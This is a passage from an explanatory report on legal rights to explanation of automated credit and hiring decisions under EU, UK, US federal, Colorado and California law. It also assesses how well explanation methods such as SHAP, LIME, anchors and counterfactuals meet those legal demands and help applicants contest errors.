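A transitional rule makes that argument hard to sustain. For high-risk systems already in use before the new date in December 2027, the Act applies to providers and deployers only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. The deployer of any credit or hiring system in use in December 2026 can therefore argue that it does not yet owe an explanation under Article 86. A private company that never significantly changes its system could avoid the duty indefinitely. Systems intended for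 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

The deployer's separate duty to tell people when it uses a high-risk system on them has also been postponed. Even if a court held that Article 86 already applied, many people who could use it would not know that AI had assessed them.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package proposed by the European Commission in November 2025 that would also change the GDPR. It would reword Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which organisations may make them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. A lender that automates every refusal would then find it easier to show that it is acting lawfully.

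The proposal would keep the rights to contest a decision and to receive information about its logic. Explanations might then matter more, because people who could no longer object to automation itself would have to object to the particular result. The package would also narrow the definition of personal data, a change the EU's data protection authorities have criticised. The narrower definition could affect which inputs an applicant can demand to see.

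None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet, so Article 22 still applies as the CJEU has interpreted it. The security consultancy usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the remaining parts of the package in the first half of 2027. The Austrian authority, in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), predicted at least two to three years of negotiations because the proposal goes well beyond technical adjustments.

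## Duties to give reasons in the United States and Britain

Under most of the European rules, an applicant has to ask for an explanation, but lenders in the United States have owed refused applicants a statement of reasons since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Having to give reasons makes it harder for lenders to hide discrimination, and the reasons help applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

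### The adverse action notice

The statement of reasons forms part of an *adverse action notice*. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. A lender that takes the second option must give reasons only if the applicant asks, and then has 30 days to do so.

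The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The imaginary lender's applicant scored 54 and needed 60, but a letter giving only those numbers would break the rule.

The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, explains what a lender has to disclose:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
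- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with repayment is unclear. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

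The commentary also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgment. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes that stage and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score, usually with up to four key factors that lowered it. The lender must still give its reasons for the refusal, which may differ from those factors. For example, missed payments may have lowered the score, while the lender refused because of the applicant's income.

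### Two lawful ways to choose the reasons

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two ways to pick the principal reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to those of either method.

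The earlier SHAP example used these two baselines. The applicant's largest shortfall was on income when compared with all applicants, but on debt when compared with those who narrowly passed. A lender that gave only the top reason could lawfully cite either income or debt for the same refusal, and the regulation does not require it to name the comparison group.

If the lender listed all three factors, both methods would produce the same list. But the applicant would read only "income, debt, length of residence", without the points lost on each or the number needed for approval. They could not tell that two years at the address would have left them a point short. They also would not see that the lender had recorded debts of €8,000, although the word "debt" might prompt them to check. The notice can therefore be accurate but do little to help applicants find errors or learn what they could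 change to get approved.

Both methods also assume that each factor adds its own points to the score. The example lender's sum works this way, but a model that scores its inputs in combination has no separate points to compare.

### The sample checklist and the two circulars

Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons and a space for others. Lenders may use the forms, but ticking the closest reason is not enough if it is not the real one. For instance, the listed reason "excessive obligations in relation to income" would poorly describe the example lender's rule, which deducts two points per thousand euros of debt whatever the applicant earns.

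The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars, which told enforcement agencies how it read the law. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, the bureau said that lenders still owed specific reasons even if their algorithms prevented them from identifying those reasons. ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported that, according to the bureau, a lender could not excuse itself because its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". On this reading, a lender may not use a model to refuse credit if it cannot find out why the model refuses people.

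The second circular, issued in September 2023 (full text in CFPB (2024)), dealt with reasons that are too vague, especially when a model uses data that applicants would not expect. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender thought of profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either, and the lender might have to give the type of shop, its location or the goods bought. The Federal Trade Commission had already alleged in 2008 that the lender CompuCredit limited customers' credit partly because they used businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

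### What remains after the withdrawal

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) bases the decision on a general policy of not issuing guidance and does not dispute the analysis in any of the documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) adds that the withdrawal is not necessarily final, because the bureau is still reviewing the documents.

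The circulars never created duties of their own, as the 2023 text stated. The statute, the regulation and the official commentary still require specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for complex models. Lenders have lost an official set of examples, and applicants have lost a public sign that the bureau would enforce the rules in this way. A lender could now argue that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough for someone refused because of their profession, but it would still have to explain how those words accurately describe the factor it scored.

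A 2026 change to Regulation B limits how people can use the reasons lenders give them. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), written for consumer lawyers, the CFPB left the rules on adverse action notices unchanged. But since 21 July 2026 the regulation has stated that ECOA does not cover *disparate impact*, meaning harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. A claim now needs evidence of intentional discrimination, which can include deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for a protected one.

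Suppose a notice told a young applicant that "length of residence" was a principal reason for the decision. If young people generally miss the address bonus more often, that difference could once have been the starting point for a disparate impact claim, but it would not be enough under the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule set aside, and NCLC points out that courts could reject the bureau's reading of the statute. Some state laws still allow disparate impact claims, as does federal housing law for mortgages.

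### Colorado's law for automated decisions

The federal duty to state reasons under ECOA covers only credit. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, extends a weaker duty to many other decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists seven areas the law covers: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential public services and benefits.

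The law applies when a technology that processes personal data "materially influences" a decision in one of these areas. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A credit score with a fixed cutoff would clearly qualify, but software that only summarises an application for a human reader generally would not. The law also excludes fraud prevention and largely exempts health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, so a hospital whose software flags a patient will usually not owe an explanation under this law.

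A deployer must give notice that it uses such a system. If the result is an adverse outcome, which can include much worse terms as well as a refusal, it must send more information within 30 days. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) summarises it, this consists of:

- an explanation of the decision and of the system's role in it
- instructions for requesting more information about the system and the data it used
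- an explanation of the person's rights and how to use them

The person can then ask to see and correct the personal data and, if commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must know the principal factors behind the output and may not simply defer to it. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them. The example applicant could therefore discover the wrong debt figure, which a federal notice need not reveal. But the right to correction covers only facts, not scores or predictions, and the deployer need not disclose its model weights or trade secrets.

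Lenders that already send federal notices may be able to adapt them instead of sending a second letter. The law will probably make more difference to job applicants. Kyle Behm, for example, did not know what was measured by the personality test that counted against him. Under the law, someone in his position would at least learn that an automated system had influenced the decision and that he could ask about it.

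### What Colorado gave up

The 2026 law replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. The earlier law would have required the deployer to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how and to what degree the AI system contributed to it, and what data the system used and where that data came from. The new law requires an explanation of the decision and the system's role, and a deployer could more easily meet that requirement with a general description.

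The 2024 law would also have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact. The new law drops these duties, which matters because a single refused applicant can rarely see a pattern across groups, even from a good letter.

### Rules and litigation in Colorado

The law requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on the content and format of the explanations. The first draft, from August 2026, proposed two alternative tests for material influence. Byte Back (2026) reports that both tests presumed such influence in certain circumstances but let companies rebut the presumption, and that one would have been easier for companies to satisfy. One relevant factor was whether the human decision-maker had the authority to reach a different result after an independent review.

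Business groups objected to a revised draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and any duty to comply. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Colorado had adopted its rules by 2 December. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), they extend to decisions about existing loans and specify when a company can decline a request for human review.

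A lawsuit may delay enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law in April 2026, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it for now. Davis Wright Tremaine says the resulting court order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. The order protects companies from enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. On 8 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended.

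Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an applicant who receives no explanation cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed.

### California

California's rules on automated decision-making technology start to bind businesses on the same day as Colorado's law. They are part of the state's consumer privacy law, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that many systems may fall outside them because that law covers only certain businesses. The rules also apply only to systems that replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making, whereas Colorado's law applies to systems that materially influence the outcome.

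A business must give notice before it uses such a system for a significant decision, like one about a job, a home or a loan. People can often opt out, and they can ask about the system's logic and how it led to the result in their case. But people who are refused loans may gain little, because the privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial laws regulate.

### Britain's new Articles 22A to 22D

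Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but Parliament has since amended it. Since 5 February 2026, four new articles have replaced the old Article 22 on automated decisions:

- Article 22A defines the decisions covered. They must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and there must be no "meaningful human involvement" in them.
- Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin.
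- Article 22C requires safeguards for all decisions covered by Article 22A. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them state their view, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets the government add detail by regulation, including on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

Under the old article, a lender could fully automate a refusal only under one of the same three exceptions as in the EU. Now it needs an exception only if it uses sensitive data. Britain has already loosened the limits on automation, as the European Commission has proposed to do, and relies more on protections that apply after a decision.

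Article 22C does not specify what information about the decision the person must receive, but its wording requires the organisation to provide it without waiting for a request. People can still request "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15. The European court's SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments came after Britain left the EU, so British courts may consider them but do not have to follow them. A British credit bureau can therefore more easily argue that its score is not itself a decision, or that a general description of its method is enough.

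In 2020 the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published detailed guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, *Explaining decisions made with AI*. It describes six kinds of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, what data the organisation used, what it did to ensure fairness, what it did to ensure safety and performance, and what it did to consider the system's impact. This is much broader than an American list of factors. But the guidance is not legally binding and predates the new articles, so it cannot settle what Article 22C requires.

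### Automatic reasons and explanations on request

The table compares what a refused applicant receives under each law when it applies.

| Law | Without asking | On request | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Principal reasons, or notice that they are available | The reasons, if the lender did not send them | Public authorities and the applicant |
| Colorado | An explanation of the decision and the system's role | The personal data used, correction of errors and human review | The attorney general |
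| California | Notice before the business uses the system | The system's logic and how it led to the result | State authorities |
| UK GDPR | Information about the decision | The logic involved, the data and human intervention | The regulator and the affected person |

An automatic notice reaches people who do not know that they have a right to reasons or that a computer was involved. It also makes lenders prepare, because a bank that must give reasons for every refusal within 30 days needs a way to generate them before it starts using a model. A company that answers only occasional requests can put this off, as Dun & Bradstreet Austria's years of dispute with one customer show.

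An explanation given on request can be longer and can address what the person wants to know. Preparing one for everybody would cost more, and many people would never read it. But part of this saving comes from not explaining decisions to people who would have benefited but did not ask.

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people and has recorded the wrong debt for 20 of them. If it explains only on request and 5% ask, about one of the 20 will see the mistake, unless people with wrong records are more likely to ask. An American notice would reach all 20, but if it gave only the word "debt" as the reason, none of them would see the wrong figure. A short automatic notice that put the recorded figures beside the main reasons would give all 20 a chance to correct the mistake. The lender already has those figures, so adding them should cost little, and it could still give fuller explanations only on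 request.

ECOA also has the advantage of applying whether a person, a model or both refused the loan. A lender therefore cannot avoid giving the applicant reasons by adding an employee who approves whatever the model recommends. Under the Colorado, California and British laws, a company can try to escape the duty by arguing that a human played a large enough part in the decision.

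## How well current methods meet the legal demands

European law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" and "clear and meaningful explanations", and American law requires specific and accurate reasons. None of these laws specifies an explanation method, so a lender that computes SHAP values or a counterfactual for every refusal cannot tell from the legal texts whether that is enough. Several groups of lawyers and computer scientists have therefore tried to translate the legal phrases into properties that an engineer can check.

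### From a legal duty to a property

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) work out what a person with a legal reason to want an explanation needs to do with it, and from this they derive the properties the explanation should have. They use four examples from European and partly German law.

| Who needs the explanation | Field of law | What it must explain |
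|---|---|---|
| A company director who relies on a model | Company law | One decision |
| A person the decision affects | Data protection law | One decision |
| The developer of a system | Product safety law | The whole model |
| The operator of a system | Product liability law | The whole model |

The director's case has had less attention than the others. Suppose a bank's director approves a large loan because a model recommended it, and the bank loses the money. The director alone is responsible for the decision, and has to compensate the bank unless they can prove that they acted with proper care. Legal scholars disagree about whether relying on a black box can count as proper care. Some accept it if the company monitors the model well and the results are correct, while others think that a decision without visible grounds is unfounded. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2011 that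 directors who rely on an expert's advice must check that it is plausible, and Fresz and colleagues say that a director using a model has to make a plausibility check too. A director would also want to keep a copy of the explanation in case of a lawsuit, while a refused applicant might never need to keep one.

Fresz and colleagues describe explanations by 17 properties. They took twelve from an earlier classification and added five that concern the process around the explanation. These six give an idea of the range:

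- *Correctness*: the explanation matches what the model does, which is faithfulness under another name.
- *Consistency*: identical inputs always get the same explanation.
- *Coherence*: the explanation fits what the reader already believes.
- *Confidence*: it states how sure the model is of its output, or how likely the explanation itself is to be right.
- *Counterability*: people have a way to object to the decision or the explanation.
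- *Constancy*: somebody can save the explanation and examine it later.

Some of these can conflict. A correct explanation of the pneumonia model, for example, would have failed the test of coherence.

Fresz and colleagues conclude that each field of law needs a different set of properties and that current methods do not fully satisfy any of them. The worst shortcomings are in correctness and confidence.

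The list of properties does not specify how to test them, because existing tests can contradict one another. A lender can use the list to find properties it has overlooked, but not to determine whether an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is correct enough for a court.

### What legal experts thought of a credit decision

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked academics and professionals who work on law and AI to assess explanations of an imaginary credit decision made by a bank's fully automated system. The participants saw several kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which point to similar applicants who got a different result. In an online questionnaire, they assessed whether the explanations made the decision understandable and let them check that it was lawful and fair. The researchers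 collected nine valid questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. They cared most about whether an explanation would help customers exercise their rights, and they doubted that these explanations would. Their verdict on GDPR compliance was mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied. The study also discusses how a bank and its customer may want different things from an explanation.

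This is a small, hand-picked group, so the study cannot show what most lawyers think. It also came out before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, when experts had less guidance on what the GDPR required. But if anything, the judgment confirmed the experts' approach, since the European court also judged explanations by whether they help people contest a decision. If specialists in AI law find the output hard to understand, most bank customers probably will too.

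*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) cites evidence that judges find counterfactuals unintuitive and of limited help in understanding a case. It recommends that explanations include two kinds of information that current methods leave out. *Legally informative* content tells people about their rights and liabilities, for example that a doctor is fully liable for a decision made with the hospital's own AI system. *Legally actionable* content is non-legal information that could later serve as evidence, like a doctor's notes in a malpractice suit. The example lender's letter could include both without a better algorithm. The recorded debt of €8,000 would be legally actionable, and a sentence on how to demand a review would be legally informative.

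*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports that lawyers and computer scientists both call for explainable AI but sometimes disagree about how explanations should help people act. Computer scientists also seldom check whether people understand their methods. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) started from a pool of more than 18,000 papers and found that only 0.7% of papers in the field tested their methods on people. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences put the share at one in five, so the figure depends heavily on which papers are included. By either count, most methods come with no evidence that they meet a legal standard such as "clear" or "comprehensible".

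### Scoring ten methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues have produced the most explicit attempt to match methods to legal texts. They rate ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, which fall into three categories:

- *Faithfulness*: the explanation names only inputs that affected the output, misses none that did, and covers the model's full rationale.
- *Robustness*: it stays stable under small or irrelevant changes, and is hard to manipulate.
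- *Complexity*: it is short, or it is detailed, depending on what the law asks for.

A legal expert on the team then read the AI Act and decided how strongly each article requires each property. A mandatory property gets a weight λ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For the right to an explanation in Article 86, the first two faithfulness properties are mandatory, as are stability and brevity, while resistance to manipulation is partly required. The articles on technical documentation call for completeness and detail instead of brevity.

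Before scoring, the scheme excludes methods of the wrong type. Article 86 concerns a single decision that has already happened, so a chart of a model's average behaviour does not qualify. Documentation has to describe the whole model in advance, which rules out LIME, anchors and counterfactuals. For each remaining method, the researchers divide the ratings by 5 and compute a weighted average within each category:

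w = Σ (λ × rating / 5) / Σ λ

A method's score for an article is the unweighted average of its three category results. The table shows this calculation for four methods under Article 86.

| Method | Names only real influences | Misses none | Stability | Resists manipulation | Brevity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
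| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first for every article that Sovrano and colleagues examined. Anchors rank second for Article 86 despite having the lowest possible rating for stability, a mandatory property. Their robustness score is only (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33, but a perfect 1.0 for brevity makes up for it. In law, someone who breaks one mandatory rule usually cannot compensate by obeying another especially well. Sovrano and colleagues mention minimum thresholds but do not set any. If each mandatory property needed a rating of at least 3, only SHAP and RuleSHAP, which builds rules from SHAP values, would remain for Article 86.

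The ratings are judgments. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT propose them, then reviewed the literature and changed every one, settling disagreements by going back to the research together. The ranking stayed the same when they moderately changed the legal weights, but this does not test the ratings. Lowering the anchors' rating for brevity from 5 to 4 would drop anchors from second place to fifth.

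Some ratings are also hard to reconcile with experiments. SHAP gets 5 for missing no real influence, although it can give an important input a value of zero. It gets 4 for stability, despite Hwang and colleagues' results. LIME gets only 2 on both faithfulness measures in the table, although it sometimes beat SHAP in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests. Sovrano and colleagues say that the 5s are for exact SHAP values and that common approximations can be less faithful. DiCE gets 1 for stability. Its random search might tell the example applicant to earn €6,000 more in one run and owe €3,000 less in the next. Both statements are true, and an applicant would be better off with both than with either alone, so it is doubtful that the law should count this variation as a fault.

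The scheme leaves out models that people can read directly, which might satisfy Article 86 better than any of the ten methods. It also rates what a method extracts from the model, not how the deployer presents it, so a deployer could use the top-ranked method and still send a letter that the recipient can't understand. Sovrano and colleagues state that the scores are not proof of compliance, and they have yet to test them in real deployments. The scheme is most useful as a record of its assumptions, since a lawyer who thinks Article 86 does not require brevity can change one weight and see how the scores change.

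### Explanation or legal justification

All of this work assumes that the law requires an accurate account of the model. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that it also requires a justification. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge does not have to report the thoughts that led to a ruling, but does have to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. SHAP and similar methods describe how a model reaches its output, because developers designed them to find faults in models.

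Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score to a court that uses an expert witness. Polish courts usually follow the expert's opinion, but a judgment cannot just state that the expert has decided. A bank should likewise have to give its own reasons for acting on a score. Sending the customer technical output instead creates what Górski calls a "regulatory fiction", in which the company complies on paper but the customer learns nothing they can use. In studies Górski cites, some of them his own, people did not know how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and a similar method, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with.

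The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate. In the case of the example lender's address bonus, no method can determine from the model whether a recent move meets that test. The lender would have to argue that a recent move counts as an economic circumstance and support this with evidence.

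Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities already point in this direction. They recommend telling people:

- which categories of data the organisation uses
- why it considers them pertinent
- how it builds any profile of the person, including the statistics behind it
- why the profile is relevant to the decision
- how it uses the profile to decide about that person

SHAP values and counterfactuals help mainly with the last item. The two "why" items need evidence from outside the model, which a lender could prepare once and reuse in every letter. Górski treats the listed items as necessary in a justification, whereas State and colleagues describe them as suggestions for good practice. Górski also reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

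Górski criticises a 2023 ruling in which an Amsterdam appeal court accepted the weights a system uses across all cases as a sufficient explanation. European case law now addresses part of his complaint, because the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires companies to explain the individual result as well. But the judgment requires a true account of the decision, which does not clearly include a justification of the rule behind it.

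A justification without a true account of how the decision was made would be dangerous, because it could cite correct figures and the right legal provisions while hiding the factor that decided the case. A judge's reasons are open to the same abuse, but a higher court can at least examine whether they support the result. A customer cannot find out whether the stated reasons alone would have led to a refusal unless someone reruns the model. Górski accepts that technical methods should inform the justification, so his proposal is best understood as requiring justification in addition to faithfulness.

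Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods. He acknowledges that these models invent facts and is working on a layer of logical rules to support them. Pratama and Tseng's faulty loan letter showed that a language model can also contradict the figures it has been given.

Prajescu and Confalonieri instead suggest that *argumentation-based* methods, which set out claims with the arguments for and against them, suit legal settings best. This format is closer to what lawyers expect. However, they present its superiority as a hypothesis, and there is still no solution for ensuring that the arguments rest on existing law and are free of bias.

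### Whether the right can be met at all

*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) goes further than Górski and calls rights to explanation reassuring but misleading. It argues that a legal explanation presupposes causes that people can understand and reasons that make the decision legitimate, while most machine-learning systems offer only statistical associations. Counterfactual and contrastive explanations, it says, cannot turn an association into a legitimate reason. The paper proposes a four-part test of whether an explanation is legally adequate, which it calls a "legitimacy bridge", and requires transparency to come with justification. It accepts that explanations can help auditors but considers them too weak a basis for holding algorithms to account.

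The argument combines the question of what caused the applicant's score with the question of what causes people to default. The first has an exact answer for the example lender, and for a complex model an investigator can at least change an input and run the model again. The mismatch is real for the second question, because a model can use time at an address without anyone knowing why it predicts repayment. But the law does not always require an answer to that question. The commentary on the American credit rules requires lenders to disclose a factor even if its connection with repayment is unclear, so a legally adequate statement of reasons can evidently include a bare statistical association.

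According to Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, Selbst and Powles suggest that a company that cannot explain a system may not lawfully use it under the GDPR. Technical difficulty would then be a reason to choose another system rather than to weaken the right to an explanation. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in the courts, similarly argues that judiciaries should take technical and organisational measures while developing a system so that people can contest its results. Requiring explainable systems is reasonable for credit scoring, but for tasks that no readable model can do, a strict reading of the requirement could rule out every system that does them well.

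Nannini also describes the "symmetry thesis" of the philosophers Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen, who hold that people and machines should face the same expectations about giving reasons. On that view, the bank can give the reasons even if the model does not reason like a lawyer. The bank chose the inputs, the training data and the cutoff, and it can justify those choices as it would a written lending policy. Sometimes its best reason for using a factor will be that the factor predicts default. Whether that is good enough depends on credit and discrimination law, and a more faithful explanation method would not settle it.

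## Using an explanation to challenge a decision

A refused applicant can use an explanation for recourse, to get approved next time, or for contestation, to have the refusal reversed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse is cooperative, because the applicant takes the decision to be sound and the advice to be honest, whereas contestation is adversarial. The lender usually writes the explanation, and may lose trust or face a lawsuit if the applicant finds a mistake in the decision.

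Advice on recourse can harm the applicant when the decision was a mistake. Suppose the imaginary lender's applicant owes €4,000, and the €8,000 on file includes a loan they have paid off. The correct score is 40 + 30 − 8 = 62, so the lender should have approved the application. If the lender writes that an income of €36,000 would have been enough, the applicant may spend a year looking for better-paid work to get a loan they already qualified for.

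To have the refusal reversed, the applicant must notice that something is wrong, find evidence of it, and take that evidence to someone who has both the power and a reason to change the decision.

### Noticing the wrong debt

Whether the applicant notices the error depends on what the lender's letter contains.

| What the letter contains | What the applicant can tell from it |
|---|---|
| The score of 54 and the pass mark of 60 | Nothing about the debt |
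| "Income, debt, length of residence" | Debt counted against them, but not which figure the lender used |
| LIME's direct fit: income 1, debt −2, address 5 | Nothing, because the numbers would be the same with the correct debt |
| SHAP values: income −5, debt −4, address −2.5 | Debt lowered the score |
| The same SHAP values, with the average debt of €6,000 | Something is wrong, because they owe less than average |
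| Anchor: the lender refuses anyone with an income of at most €30,000 and debts of at least €8,000 | They do not meet the second condition |
| Counterfactual: approval with an income of €36,000 | Nothing about the debt |
| Counterfactual: approval with debts of €5,000 | They already owe less than that |
| The recorded figures | The debt is wrong |

With the correct debt, the SHAP value would have been −2 × (4 − 6) = +4 instead of −4. An applicant who sees only the −4 cannot tell that the sign is wrong.

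If an anchor for a refusal has a precision of 100%, everyone who meets its conditions is refused. So if an applicant would have been approved with the correct data, that data must fail at least one of the conditions. The applicant can find the error by comparing each condition with the facts. An anchor with lower precision doesn't guarantee this.

A counterfactual reveals an error only if the lender happens to choose the right one. With the distance measure that Wachter and colleagues suggest, the income change was the smaller of the two, so the letter would not have revealed the error. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses a woman called Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. Such errors tend to be random, so no procedure can ensure that Aisha gets the counterfactual that would reveal hers. Huang and Grote think the bank should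 ask her to confirm its record and rerun the application if she corrects it. This needs no explanation method, and a lender that did it before deciding would spare the applicant the dispute.

### Wrong about the person or wrong given the data

A decision can also be wrong even when every figure on file is accurate. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines "wrong" by comparing the lender's decision with two ideals. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let τ (tau) be the chance of repayment the lender requires. A decision of 1 means approval.

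- d\* = y. The lender approves exactly those people who would repay.
- d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ. Here x is the applicant's true data, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those data repays.
- d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ. This is the actual decision, based on the model's estimate p̂ and the recorded data x̃.

A decision is *normatively contestable* if it is wrong about the person (d̂(x̃) ≠ d\*). It is *epistemically contestable* if it is wrong given the person's true data (d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x)). Suppose a lender requires a chance of repayment above 80%, and 70% of applicants with the same data would repay. Refusing all of them is right given the data but wrong about the 70% who would repay. The lender accepted such errors when it chose its threshold.

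Both definitions hold the lender to its own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because people settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender cannot easily reject a standard it set itself. The approach does not cover objections to the standard itself, such as the argument that 80% is too strict or that time at an address should not count.

### An error somewhere nearby

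Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find a model's mistakes by comparing explanations with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea by pairing three explanation methods with common rules of thumb. A counterfactual can conflict with the rule that nearly identical people should get the same decision. LIME can conflict with the rule that a certain change should never help, and an anchor can conflict with the rule that certain facts are enough for approval.

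A decision tree trained on German credit data refused an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. It would have approved a request for 1,382, only 38 more, and LIME also indicated that asking for more would help. This absurd-looking result does not show that the refusal was the mistake, because the tree might instead have been wrong to approve the larger request.

A simple example shows that this can happen. Let x be a number from 0 to 1 that equals the true chance of repayment, and let the lender require a chance of at least 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise. Someone at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. These two people are much alike and get different decisions, so the model has made an error. The error is approving the person at 0.26, whose true chance of repayment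 is also below 0.5, so the person at 0.20 has no grounds to challenge the refusal.

LIME can establish even less. Near x = 0.60, the same model's estimate falls as the true chance rises, and LIME would accurately show this wrong direction. Yet the model correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of that point, so its wrong estimates there lead to no wrong decisions.

The argument about anchors is less convincing. The counterexample uses a person who does not meet the conditions of the rule of thumb. If an applicant does meet them, and the rule is sufficient for approval, then the refusal was wrong. But the applicant can show this from the rule and the refusal alone, without the anchor.

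All this depends on intuitions that may be wrong. Two people aged 17 and 18 can submit almost identical applications, but a lender has good reason to treat them differently if only one can legally sign for a loan.

The credit example is also extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues let the tree overfit on purpose, and they picked the closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants. The tree was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. A real lender that found such a conflict should at least investigate it. Huang and Grote allow for this by distinguishing between evidence that is enough to trigger a review and evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. A counterfactual that defies common sense could be enough for a review.

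Discrimination is different, because the law can forbid a model to depend on a factor even when its prediction is correct. According to Huang and Grote, a job applicant who learns that they would have got an interview if they had been white, with everything else the same, may need no further grounds to contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside, so their results do not count against using counterfactuals to challenge discrimination.

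### Evidence that justifies a reversal

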